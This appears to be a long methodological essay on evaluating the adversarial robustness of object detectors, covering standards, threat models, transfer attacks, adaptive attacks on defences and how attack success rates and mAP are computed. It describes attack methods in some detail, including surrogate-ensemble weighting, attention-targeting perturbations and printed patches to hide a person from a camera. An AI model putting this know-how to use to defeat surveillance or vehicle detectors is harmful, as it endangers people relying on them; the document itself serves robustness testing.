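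ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a voluntary document, deals more directly with AI in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the AI component and assemble evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This evidence can include the results of attack tests. The manufacturer sets the target values for its own vehicle.

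### Voluntary guidance on attacks and robustness

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used catalogue of attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes it, but it has no legal force. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

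For a detector test, the catalogue is most useful as a check that no important type of attack is missing. It classes evasion, which includes adversarial examples, as a violation of integrity, meaning that the output is wrong. It classes energy-latency attacks, which testers might otherwise overlook, as violations of availability. These include slowdown attacks such as Phantom Sponges. The catalogue also covers poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before deployment. Poisoning needs a different kind of test.

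Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, saying that this depends on the application. That is reasonable, since the threshold for missing a pedestrian should differ from the threshold for missing a scratch. But two testers who follow their catalogue can therefore describe an attack in the same words and still disagree about whether the detector passed.

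The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to measure the robustness of neural networks in general. It is voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it binding. The first part is a technical report that gives background on existing methods (ISO, 2021).

The second part, which ISO (2023) published as a full standard, covers formal methods. These try to prove mathematically that a network behaves correctly for every permitted input, which ordinary testing cannot do. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million values. If an attacker can raise or lower each value by one level, or leave it unchanged, there are 3 to the power of 1.8 million possible images, a number with more than 850,000 digits. A formal method calculates limits on the network's output for the whole set, without trying each image.

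The tester first has to state a property, for example that the pedestrian's confidence score stays above 0.70 under every such change. The method can then give three results:

- a proof that the property always holds;
- a counterexample, which in this case is an adversarial example;
- no conclusion, for instance because the calculated limits are too loose.

A proof is stronger evidence than a failed attack, because a better attacker might succeed where the tester did not. However, the proof covers only the property and images that the tester chose. A proof about pixel changes of one level does not cover a patch whose pixels can take any value. The standard explains how to select and apply formal methods and leaves the choice of property to the tester.

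The third part, on statistical methods, is closer to ordinary detector testing, where researchers run an attack on a sample of images and report an average. Like the second part, it provides a method for selecting and applying techniques. ISO (2025) circulated a draft for comment in December 2025 and has since registered the final draft for formal approval. Statistical results depend heavily on the sample. The average result over random disturbances can be good even when a deliberate attacker can find a rare disturbance that defeats the detector.

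### HEART, a public testing library

The US Department of Defense has an open-source Python library for its testers called HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. IBM Research develops it as part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a defence programme for testing AI, according to HEART's *DoD Tutorial*. The HEART introduction describes it as a selected subset of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a larger library that the Linux Foundation AI and Data Foundation maintains. HEART groups its attacks by whether they could work in the physical world, what kind of perturbation they use, and whether they are white-box or black-box.

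The library's documentation is more specific about measurement than the AI Act. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* recommends reporting a model's performance "as a function of attack effort", such as the size of the perturbation or the number of queries to the model. For detectors, it recommends mAP and separate measures for objects that disappear, objects that the detector invents and objects that it mislabels.

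The table gives the YOLOv3 scores that Winter and colleagues report under EBAD, as mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. These scores show why testing at a single level of effort is not enough.

| Version of YOLOv3 | No attack (%) | ε = 10 (%) | ε = 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 22.0 | 18.1 |
| Further trained on clean images | 75.8 | 48.7 | 28.1 |

The second version leads by 26.7 points at ε = 10 but by only 10 points at ε = 50, so a tester who reported only the larger budget would miss most of the difference between the two versions. The first row also shows that the original detector has already lost most of its accuracy at ε = 10. Raising ε to 50 lowers its accuracy by only another 3.9 points, so an attacker would gain little by making the change more visible.

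HEART also distinguishes "robust" performance, which is measured on all the test samples after the attack, from "adversarial" performance, which is measured only on those the model got right beforehand. If an image classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly, and an attack leaves 40 of those 80 correct and the other 20 still wrong, its robust accuracy is 40 per cent and its adversarial accuracy is 50 per cent. The distinction is harder to apply to a detector, because it may find only two of the three objects in a picture, and HEART's definition doesn't specify whether that picture counts as "right". A defence contractor who uses HEART still has to agree on a rule with the customer, as well as on the score the detector must reach.

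### A duty to test without an agreed measure

The AI Act will require providers to test many high-risk systems against thresholds set in advance, but it does not specify which attack to run or what score to reach. This is partly deliberate, because one threshold could not suit both a medical device and a face-identification camera. Lawmakers expected harmonised standards to supply the detail. If a provider follows one of these European technical standards, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. But the standards are late, and the European Union gave the delay as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The Omnibus asks the Commission to request further standards without undue delay.

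Without a common test, a detector could pass its own provider's test and fail another's. Suppose two providers start with YOLOv3 and require at least 60 per cent mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The first trains and tests with OSFD, and the second trains and tests with EBAD at ε = 50. In the results of Winter and colleagues, the first provider's detector scores 69.1 per cent on its own test and 53.5 per cent on the second provider's. The second provider's detector scores 66.0 per cent on its own test and 49.4 per cent on the first provider's. Each provider could truthfully report that its detector had passed an adversarial test with a 60 per cent threshold.

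## What the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A test result applies only to attackers who fit that description, so two providers who assume different attackers can each pass their own test and fail the other's.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences that draws mostly on image classifiers, argue that without a threat model a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Anyone can defeat a camera by taping over the lens. They divide a threat model into goals, knowledge and capabilities. For detectors it helps to split capabilities into access and permitted changes, which gives four entries:

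- Goal: the wrong output the attacker wants, and for which objects.
- Knowledge: what he knows about the architecture, weights, training data and defences.
- Access: what he can send to the detector and what he gets back, such as boxes, scores or loss values.
- Permitted changes: what he may alter in the image or the scene, and by how much.

### Two attackers of one pedestrian detector

Suppose a firm sells a camera that sounds an alarm when its detector finds a person in a yard at night. One attacker is a technician at the firm, and the other is a stranger who wants to cross the yard.

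| Entry | Insider with the weights | Stranger with a printed shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The detector misses every person | The detector misses him |
| Knowledge | Architecture, weights, training data and any defence | The brand of the camera |
| Access | Runs a copy as often as he likes and reads scores, losses and gradients | Can walk past and listen for the alarm |
| Permitted changes | Every pixel of every frame, by up to 8 levels out of 255 | The front of his shirt, in any colours a printer can produce |

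Simulating an insider who can edit the video before it reaches the detector is useful for testing the worst case, even though a real burglar with that access could replay footage of the empty yard from the night before. Carlini and colleagues separate worst-case tests from tests against a real adversary, and only the latter need a realistic attacker. Their example is a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, whereas an attacker with access to the model's gradients can search for one directly.

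The stranger is a more realistic attacker than the technician, but he has to compute his adversarial pattern on some model. If the firm built its camera's detector from weights that anyone can download, he may know almost as much as the technician. The technician could also sell him the weights.

Much of the research on printed patterns studies this mixed attacker, who has an insider's knowledge of the detector but can only change what he wears or carries. Nguyen and colleagues list three attacks with a physical version, including the person-hiding patch by Thys and colleagues, and class all three as white-box. The success rate in such an experiment may be much higher than an attacker without the detector's weights could achieve.

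### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Researchers usually describe the attacker's knowledge and access with one of three labels. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights and how it was trained. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but may be able to send it images and see the results. A grey-box attack is anything in between.

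Researchers use the term "grey-box" differently. Winter and colleagues give the example of a grey-box attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, while Nguyen and colleagues mention one who may not know the architecture. Carlini and colleagues classify attacks with access to the training data as a type of black-box attack, though others would call them grey-box.

EBAD, the mislabelling attack from the earlier tables, has collected nearly every label. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, designed it for an attacker who holds several surrogate models, which he attacks in place of the real target. He looks for one perturbation that makes all of them report a false label of his choice, by minimising

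α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + α_N L_N

Here Lᵢ is the loss of surrogate i, measured against the false label, and αᵢ is the weight the attacker gives it. Equal weights work badly, because different detectors calculate their losses differently. YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's, so an attacker who minimises the plain sum mostly attacks YOLOv3. Cai and colleagues balance the surrogates by setting

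αᵢ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) ÷ (N × Lᵢ)

If two surrogates have losses of 60 and 1, their weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, so each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the sum.

So far the attacker has not queried the victim, the detector he wants to fool. He now sends it the altered image, reads its loss against the false label, moves one of the weights up or down, and computes a new image. He keeps whichever weight gives the lowest loss, and repeats this for up to five queries in the main experiment.

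Cai and colleagues attacked DETR on PASCAL VOC with changes of at most 10 levels out of 255, counting an attack as successful if DETR reported the chosen label in roughly the right place (an IoU above 0.3). With equal weights, 5.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. Balancing raised this to 12.2 per cent, and adding access to feedback from DETR raised it to 29.0 per cent, though part of that last gain may come simply from having several attempts.

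An outside attacker could not get the detector's training loss from an ordinary camera that returns only its final boxes, because the loss depends on many candidate detections that never reach the final output.

Cai and colleagues call EBAD a black-box attack, and Nguyen and colleagues list it as one. Winter and colleagues mention it under both black-box and grey-box in their taxonomy, but settle on grey-box because the attack has access to the victim's loss. In their own experiments, Winter and colleagues ran it as a white-box attack by also using the victim as one of the surrogates. YOLOv3's fall from 75.8 to 22.0 per cent under EBAD, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, is therefore a white-box result.

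Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, divide attacks into those built on a surrogate model and those built on the victim itself. They put both EBAD and OATB in the victim group, although the OATB paper's title describes that attack as transfer-based and black-box.

Some labels do not describe what the attacker is assumed to know. Nguyen and colleagues also label a white-box attack "grey" or "black" if its inventors showed that it transfers well to other models. TOG, the family of attacks that Chow and colleagues ran in 2020, therefore receives all three labels, although an attacker needs a model's gradients to compute these attacks.

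A tester can avoid confusion by writing out what the attacker has and can do. One line is enough, such as "The attacker has two surrogate models, may send five images, and sees the training loss after each." A reader can then judge whether an outsider at the deployment site could do the same.

### Attackers who know about the defence

If the firm adds a defence to its camera, the threat model must state whether the attacker knows about it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider such attacks the most important part of testing a defence, and think tests without them are of very limited use. Existing attacks were tuned against existing models, so they may fail against a new defence because of problems that an informed attacker could quickly fix.

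Gradient masking can make a detector seem robust when it is not. Suppose the camera rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before detection. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient ascent has no direction to follow. The usual attack then fails, and a tester may wrongly conclude that the defence works. An attacker can still find images that fool the detector by leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient, or by estimating useful directions from repeated queries.

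Some defences for detectors check whether the objects in a picture belong together. SCEME, for example, learns which objects normally appear together and flags those that do not. Such a check should catch an attack that makes the detector label a stop sign as a boat, so a test that picks false labels at random would make the defence look good. Nguyen and colleagues describe two attacks, ADC and ZQA, that evade these checks by choosing labels that fit the scene. Such an attacker would make the detector label the stop sign as a traffic light.

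Patch removal has a similar weakness. *Segment and Complete*, a defence that finds patches and paints over them, was trained on noisy-looking patches. Winter and colleagues note that it works less well against natural-looking ones. An attacker who knows this will print a patch that looks like an ordinary picture.

Carlini and colleagues follow the rule used in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They allow small secrets, like an encryption key, if the owner can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out from queries. A random choice that the camera makes afresh for each frame would qualify, but the detector's weights would not, because replacing them means retraining the model and updating every camera the firm has sold.

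A reader can sometimes spot a weak test of a defence from the reported scores. An attack should damage a detector more when it is computed on that detector than when it is computed on a different one, and Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that it does. In the experiments by Winter and colleagues, the undefended YOLOv3 showed a clear difference. Its mAP at IoU 0.5 was 6.6 per cent under OSFD images made for YOLOv3 and 22.4 per cent under those made for Faster R-CNN. After adversarial training on OSFD images, the two scores were almost equal, at 69.1 and 69.8 per cent.

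The gap almost disappeared. This could mean that the detector is now robust or, as discussed earlier, that the attack images were suited only to the old weights. Running a new attack against the new weights, preferably with a method not used in training, would help show which explanation is correct.

### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker without the model's weights usually computes a perturbation on a surrogate model and hopes it also works on the target. Transfer is the effect that an adversarial example made on one model has on another, and testers measure it by giving the same altered images to both. Researchers also use the word for perturbations that still work after other changes. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish transfer across images, resolutions, training datasets, backbones, and detectors.

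Even a small difference between surrogate and target can make an attack ineffective. This happened with every version of TOG that Winter and colleagues ran using the two implementations of YOLOv3 mentioned earlier, one from the original TOG software and one from MMDetection, an open-source collection of detectors. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Goal of the TOG attack | YOLOv3 from the TOG software (%) | YOLOv3 from MMDetection (%) |
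|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Random error | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

Winter and colleagues present the right-hand column as evidence that TOG transfers poorly, not that MMDetection's YOLOv3 is robust, and another experiment supports them. Nguyen and colleagues rewrote TOG to run it directly on that detector. With ten steps and a budget of 10 levels out of 255, the random-error version cut mAP on COCO from 52.8 to 21.7 per cent. The datasets and settings differ, so the sizes of the two drops are not strictly comparable, but the detector clearly has no special resistance to TOG.

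The stranger therefore has a harder task than the insider, even if he correctly guesses which design the camera uses. He can improve his chances by attacking several surrogates at once, as EBAD does, or by disturbing features that many detectors share, as OSFD does.

The choice of surrogate matters as well. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, DINO was the detector that resisted transferred attacks best. CAA, EBAD and Phantom Sponges each lowered its mAP at IoU 0.5 by less than 5 per cent of its clean value. OSFD lowered it by more, by an amount that depended on the surrogate:

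| Surrogate used for OSFD | Surrogate's backbone | Relative loss of DINO's mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 15.4 |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 (convolutional) | 27.3 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T (transformer) | 40.2 |

DINO's backbone is Swin-L, a larger version of Swin-T. The paper nevertheless concludes that none of the tested attacks transfer to modern transformer detectors such as DINO. A loss of 40.2 per cent is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. An attacker can choose the surrogate, so the largest loss is the one a buyer of DINO should care about.

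The similar backbone probably explains some of the extra damage, but one surrogate is weak evidence. Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD on 49 surrogate-victim pairs and found that a shared backbone often helped the attack only a little. Attacks using surrogates with the same ResNet-50 backbone cut RetinaNet's mAP by up to 19.05 per cent, but never cut DETR's or FCOS's by more than 10 per cent.

### Does a failed transfer mean that the detector is robust?

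The inference fails in every case where somebody has also attacked the detector directly with a strong method. It is especially tempting for testers who have no attack that runs directly on their detector.

The AFOG attack, with changes of up to 30 levels, cut DETR's mAP at IoU 0.5 from 80.3 to 13.23 per cent. When Winter and colleagues scaled the attacked images back, mAP was 66.56 per cent. They used the same detector and weights, so this tested transfer across resolutions. A tester who saw only the 66.56 would think DETR fairly robust, but mAP recovered because scaling blends neighbouring pixels and destroys some of the perturbation's fine pattern.

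The firm could also use the same two numbers to promote a worthless defence. If it resized every frame before detection, it could report that this recovered 53 of the 67 points that AFOG had removed. However, AFOG was not designed to survive resizing. An adaptive attacker would include the resizing in the attack calculation and, if the size varied, average over many sizes, as ShapeShifter did for its printed signs. Whether this would succeed against DETR is an open question, and it cannot be answered from the 66.56.

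Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of their main benchmark because of this fragility. That makes sense for a benchmark about transfer, but it means the main tables include no direct attack on DETR or DINO. DINO's low losses in those tables therefore apply only to attackers without direct access to the model.

A small version of YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone is an even clearer counterexample. In the 49 pairs tested by Nguyen and colleagues, it lost the least of the seven detectors to attacks computed on other detectors, an average of 4.41 per cent of its mAP, but the most to an attack computed on itself, 43.38 per cent. Ranking the detectors by robustness to transferred attacks would therefore have put the one most vulnerable to a direct attack first.

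Nguyen and colleagues conclude that robustness to white-box attacks and robustness to black-box attacks are not correlated. The example supports this conclusion, but their white-box figures all come from EBAD, which is a poor choice for measuring the worst case. DETR lost 8.01 per cent of its mAP to EBAD computed on DETR itself, less than the 8.81 per cent it lost to EBAD computed on RetinaNet. In a separate experiment, random noise of the same maximum size reduced its mAP by 5.54 per cent. When an attack with full access does barely more damage than noise, and less than an attack without access, the tester should suspect that the attack is too weak to measure the worst case.

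That suspicion was right. Jayasundara and colleagues published a direct attack on transformer detectors in August 2026 that leaves DETR almost blind. It targets the encoder, the part of the network in which each position in the feature grid gathers information from other positions. For each position, the encoder computes attention scores, which determine how much weight the other positions receive. The attack takes the positions that lie inside detected objects, sets false target scores for them, and searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

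mean of [ Z(x + δ) − Z* ]², with no pixel changing by more than ε

Z(x + δ) is the attention scores on the altered image, and Z* is the false targets. One choice of Z* makes all the scores equal, so a position on a pedestrian draws as much on the sky and the road as on the rest of the pedestrian. Another reverses their order, so scores of 5, 3 and 1 become 0, 2 and 4. The formula does not include the detection loss, and the attacker never checks the boxes during the search.

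The table shows mAP on COCO, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, for DETR and for DINO with a Swin-L backbone. Jayasundara and colleagues took the figures for the transferred attacks and AFOG from the paper that introduced AFOG. The budget for the last three rows is 8 levels out of 255. The seven transferred attacks had larger budgets, mostly about 16 levels.

| Attack | DETR (%) | DINO (%) |
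|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Seven attacks transferred from surrogates | 6.0 to 28.6 | 42.3 to 50.7 (five of the seven) |
| Random noise | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| AFOG, computed on the detector itself | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Attention attack, computed on the detector itself | 0.97 | 1.44 |

DINO keeps at least 74 per cent of its accuracy under every transferred attack in the table, but loses more than 97 per cent of it to a direct attack with half the budget. This settles the doubt about the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, which tested DINO with the same backbone. DINO resisted attacks transferred from the surrogates they used, but it is not robust to an attacker who has its weights.

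The outsider's difficulty seems to come less from transformers as such than from the convolutional surrogates that attackers had mostly been using. A surrogate from the transformer family appears to close much of the gap. Jayasundara and colleagues also computed attacks on DETR and tested the images on a version of DINO with the same ResNet-50 backbone, then did the reverse. DINO's averaged mAP fell from 49.2 to 12.19 per cent and DETR's from 42.1 to 12.35. AFOG transferred nearly as well, leaving DINO at 17.81 and DETR at 13.20.

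These results come from one preprint, and the two detectors share a backbone. Jayasundara and colleagues report no transfer to DINO with the Swin-L backbone and no test in which they resized the altered images, a step that made AFOG fail. I expect an outsider to do worse against a real camera than these figures suggest.

### Detectors trained on images and text

Some newer detectors learn from pictures paired with written descriptions, so a user can name the objects to look for. The best-known examples are GLIP and Grounding DINO, which extends the DINO detector with language. These detectors might resist attacks better because they learn from larger and more varied data.

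Nguyen and colleagues tested this with EBAD on the 5,000 images of the COCO validation set. They altered the images using three groups of surrogates, with RetinaNet as the victim for tuning, and then ran other detectors on the altered images. The table shows some of the results as the relative loss of mAP at IoU 0.5, with a perturbation budget of 10 levels out of 255.

| Detector | Random noise (%) | Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 (%) | Those two plus FCOS and SSD (%) | YOLOv3 and GLIP (%) |
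|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 5.32 | 15.14 | 23.29 | 12.15 |
| DETR | 5.54 | 16.61 | 25.47 | 12.50 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 2.41 | 7.03 | 9.45 | 5.93 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 1.94 | 4.26 | 6.33 | 4.78 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 2.91 | 5.82 | 9.14 | 7.95 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 2.45 | 4.12 | 6.06 | 4.90 |

GLIP and Grounding DINO lose little accuracy, and in most cases random noise alone accounts for a third or more of that loss. But the small YOLOv3, the detector that collapsed under a direct attack, does about as well as the smaller Grounding DINO under the four-surrogate attack. A small loss of accuracy in this table is therefore weak evidence that training on text makes a detector robust.

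The choice of surrogate also matters. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced Faster R-CNN with GLIP in the two-surrogate group, the loss of the smaller Grounding DINO rose from 5.82 to 7.95 per cent, while DETR's fell from 16.61 to 12.50 per cent. Attacks using four older surrogates still did more damage to both detectors than attacks using the pair with GLIP. The experiment did not test Grounding DINO against attacks using a group made up mainly of similar detectors.

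The averages also understate the effect on small objects. Under the four-surrogate attack, Grounding DINO with the Swin-B backbone lost 3.46 per cent of its mAP (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95) on large objects but 14.19 per cent on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. For the camera in the yard, those small objects are the people at the far fence, whom the owner most wants to notice early.

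The survey includes only one direct attack on GLIP, EBAD, which reduced its mAP by 14.85 per cent. Given what happened to DETR, that figure is no reassurance about GLIP's performance in the worst case.

### What each threat model bounds

Let R be the mAP that a detector would keep under the best possible attack within a given threat model. Testers never know R, because they can run only the attacks they have. Any one of those attacks might be weaker than the best, so

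R ≤ the lowest mAP measured under any attack that fits the threat model

Carlini and colleagues describe attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness. Only a proof can give a lower bound. For DETR with full access, EBAD alone would have put the upper bound at an averaged mAP of 34.9 per cent, but AFOG lowered it to 4.1 and the attention attack to 0.97. The stronger attacks revealed a weakness DETR already had. A white-box test approaches the worst case only if the attack is strong and suited to the detector, and calling a test white-box does not guarantee this.

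If a detector withstood a strong white-box attack, it would also withstand any black-box attacker who makes the same kind of change, because knowing less cannot help the attacker. Withstanding a black-box attack does not imply withstanding a white-box one, as DINO shows. Results for one kind of change also don't carry over to others, so a detector that withstands noise of 8 levels on every pixel may still miss a man in a printed shirt.

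Carlini and colleagues think that a model that fails the noise test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This seems right for an attacker who has the camera model's weights and can print several attempts. It is less convincing for a stranger, who has to build the attack on a different model and whose attack must still work after printing and an unknown resize, so the firm needs a separate test for this attacker.

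| Test | What a low score establishes | What a high score establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong direct attack, adapted to any defence | An insider can do at least this much damage | Some evidence about the worst case, for this kind of change only |
| Transfer from several surrogates, including one close to the target | An outsider without the weights can do at least this much damage, if he can make the same changes | Some evidence about outsiders, none about insiders |
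| Transfer from one distant surrogate | The detector is vulnerable even to a poorly equipped attacker | Almost nothing |
| Attack that ignores the defence | The defence does not work | Almost nothing |

The two tests in the lower half are the easiest to run, but a high score on either does not show how well the detector would hold up against a worst-case attacker or a plausible outsider. For the yard camera, the firm should run the direct attack to learn how badly the detector would fail if its weights leaked. To test against an outsider, it should compute patterns on several surrogates without using its own weights, print them, and have somebody walk across the yard with them.

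## Attack success rate and loss of accuracy

After someone walks across the yard in the printed shirt, the firm has to decide whether the attack worked. The detector might draw no box around him, label him "dog", or draw a "person" box that covers only his legs. Most studies summarize such outcomes as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, or as a loss of mAP. Researchers calculate both in several ways, and two correct calculations can give very different numbers for the same attack.

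### Three goals, three formulas

Chow and colleagues use a separate success rate for each goal. They run the detector on the clean image and on the attacked one, then compare the boxes. Two boxes match if their IoU is at least a chosen threshold t. In the formulas below, "clean boxes" are those the detector returns on clean images.

- Vanishing: ASR = clean boxes with no match on the attacked image ÷ all clean boxes
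- Fabrication: ASR = images with more boxes after the attack than before ÷ all images
- Mislabelling: ASR = clean boxes with a match that has the attacker's chosen label ÷ all clean boxes

The vanishing and mislabelling rates are percentages of objects, but the fabrication rate is a percentage of images. A vanishing rate of 60 per cent and a fabrication rate of 60 per cent therefore do not describe equally strong attacks. The fabrication rate is 100 per cent whether an attack adds one box to every image or 500. If an attack erases three real objects from an image and adds three false ones, that image counts as a failed fabrication because the number of boxes has not changed.

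The vanishing formula does not depend on the label, so a pedestrian whose box is now labelled "dog" does not count as vanished. This keeps vanishing separate from mislabelling, though many other studies would count the pedestrian as missed.

The denominator is also unusual because it comes from the detector's own output, not from human annotations. The advantage is that the attacker gets no credit for objects the detector would have missed anyway. But if the detector draws a false "person" box around a lamp post in the clean image and the attack removes it, the removal counts as a success even though it improves the output.

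A success rate for a specific goal can show whether an attack still has its intended effect on another model. Chow and colleagues computed a vanishing attack on one version of SSD, using a photograph of a person with a bicycle. The altered image made both objects disappear from the output of a second version of SSD. A small YOLOv3 also made mistakes on the image, but not the intended ones. Both results would lower mAP, but only the SSD result would count toward the vanishing rate.

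### One attack, five success rates

Suppose a test set has 100 images with 200 objects in total, and the detector correctly finds 180 of them in the clean images. Under attack, it misses 90 of those 180, mislabels 30 and still finds 60 correctly. It also misses the same 20 objects as before and produces no false boxes elsewhere. In 40 images every detection disappears, and in 25 others at least one does.

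| What the tester counts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Images that lost every detection | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
| Detected objects that vanished | 90 ÷ 180 | 50% |
| All objects that have no box under attack | (90 + 20) ÷ 200 | 55% |
| Images that lost at least one detection | (40 + 25) ÷ 100 | 65% |
| Detected objects that vanished or got a wrong label | (90 + 30) ÷ 180 | 67% |

All of these figures are correct, and the best choice depends on what the detector is for. An intruder alarm goes off if the detector finds any one of three burglars, so its owner should count the images in which the attack removed every detection. For a car, which has to avoid every pedestrian, the maker should count the images in which the attack removed at least one.

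The 55 per cent includes 20 objects on which the detector fails even without an attack, so an attack that had no effect would still score 10 per cent. A report that uses this rate needs to give the rate on clean images next to it.

The three formulas from Chow and colleagues would give 50 per cent for vanishing and zero for fabrication. For mislabelling they would give 17 per cent (30 ÷ 180), provided that all 30 wrong labels are the ones the attacker chose. An attacker who accepted any error would report 67 per cent.

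Rates per image also depend on how crowded the images are, even when the attack is equally strong. If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of hiding each pedestrian, independently of the others, it succeeds on 10 per cent of images with one pedestrian. With five pedestrians per image, the chance that it hides at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, and the chance that it hides all five is 0.001 per cent.

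### Thresholds

Every success rate also depends on how closely a box has to fit and how confident the detector has to be. The evaluation of EBAD, the mislabelling attack from the earlier sections, accepts a fairly loose fit. According to Winter and colleagues, the evaluation of ASC, a vanishing attack that changes a few pixels around an object's outline, uses a stricter rule that includes a confidence threshold. APRICOT is a collection of photographs of printed patches meant to make detectors report objects that do not exist. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a defence against patches, uses APRICOT's rule for these false objects and its own rule for people who hide behind a patch.

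| Rule | Attacker's goal | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| EBAD | Mislabelling | A box with the chosen label has an IoU above 0.3 with the object |
| ASC | Vanishing | No box has both an IoU above 0.5 and a confidence above a threshold that depends on the detector |
| APRICOT | Fabrication | At least one false box has a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.1 with the patch |
| Ma and colleagues, own test | Vanishing | No box has both a confidence above 0.9 and an IoU above 0.5 with the person |

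A stricter IoU threshold makes vanishing attacks look stronger and mislabelling attacks look weaker. In an earlier example, a pedestrian's box that moved 40 pixels right and 40 down had an IoU of 0.32 with its correct position. If the label is still "person", a tester with a threshold of 0.5 records that the pedestrian vanished, while one with a threshold of 0.3 records that the attack failed. If the label is now "dog", the tester with the 0.3 threshold records a successful mislabelling, and the one with the 0.5 threshold does not.

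Similarly, a low confidence threshold helps an attacker who wants to create false objects, and a high one helps an attacker who wants to hide real ones. Both rules in Ma and colleagues therefore favour the attacker. That is a cautious choice for a paper about a defence, but it makes the undefended detectors look worse than they might be in use.

In Ma and colleagues' own test, a person wore a printed patch on video, and the attack's success rate indoors was 99 per cent against YOLOv3 and 42 per cent against Faster R-CNN. They counted the attack as a success if the detector's confidence was below 0.9, a threshold they chose because everyone in the videos was clearly visible. A detection with a confidence of 0.85 therefore counted as a success for the attacker, although a product with a threshold of 0.70 would have reported the person. They compare the undefended detectors with three defences,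 but the person wears the patch in every comparison, so readers cannot tell how often the confidence would have been below 0.9 without it.

The success rate depends on the attacker's goal as well as on the thresholds. On the APRICOT photographs, the overall success rate against undefended detectors was 42.4 per cent for attacks meant to produce a false detection of any class, but 8.2 per cent for those meant to produce one of a particular class.

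Ma and colleagues also report mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for these photographs, but they treat the patch as the object to find, so a high score means that the attack worked. A reader who assumes the usual meaning would rank the defences in reverse order.

### What a loss of mAP hides

Missed objects, wrong labels, badly placed boxes and false boxes can all lower mAP, so a tester can use the loss of mAP to compare attacks that have different goals, without having to define a successful attack. But the size of the loss depends on which version of mAP the tester uses, and some serious failures barely change the score.

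The measured loss of accuracy can be much larger when average precision is averaged over several IoU thresholds than when it is calculated at one. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested NAPGuard, which detects adversarial patches, on ordinary photographs of people and then on street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. Its average precision fell from 99.46 to 58.15 per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.5, a relative loss of 42 per cent. Averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, it fell from 76.64 to 20.95 per cent, a relative loss of 73 per cent. The detector often drew its boxes too small, which stricter thresholds penalise more. Here the change of dataset caused the loss, but an attack that shrinks or shifts boxes would also reduce the averaged score by a larger proportion.

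There are also two ways to state the loss itself:

- Absolute drop = clean mAP − mAP under attack
- Relative drop = absolute drop ÷ clean mAP

Attack success rate and loss of accuracy can rank two detectors differently. The table shows the effect of EBAD with a budget of 30 levels out of 255. I converted its figures from the relative drops that Winter and colleagues report at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

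| Detector | Clean mAP (%) | mAP under EBAD (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 19.3 | 56.5 | 74.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 21.8 | 57.5 | 72.5 |

Faster R-CNN lost more points, but YOLOv3 lost a larger share of its original score. During an attack, the user of a detector depends on the remaining score, which is slightly higher for Faster R-CNN.

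Because mAP is an average over classes, a complete failure on one class may lower it only slightly. PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so if a detector scores 80 per cent on "person" and an attack makes it miss every person without affecting anything else, mAP falls by 80 ÷ 20, or 4 points. On COCO, which has 80 classes, it falls by 1 point, even though the attack would let an intruder go undetected.

Average precision depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not on their size. Suppose an attack halves every score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.45. The order stays the same, so average precision does not change, as long as the tester includes boxes with low scores. But a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.70 now returns no boxes.

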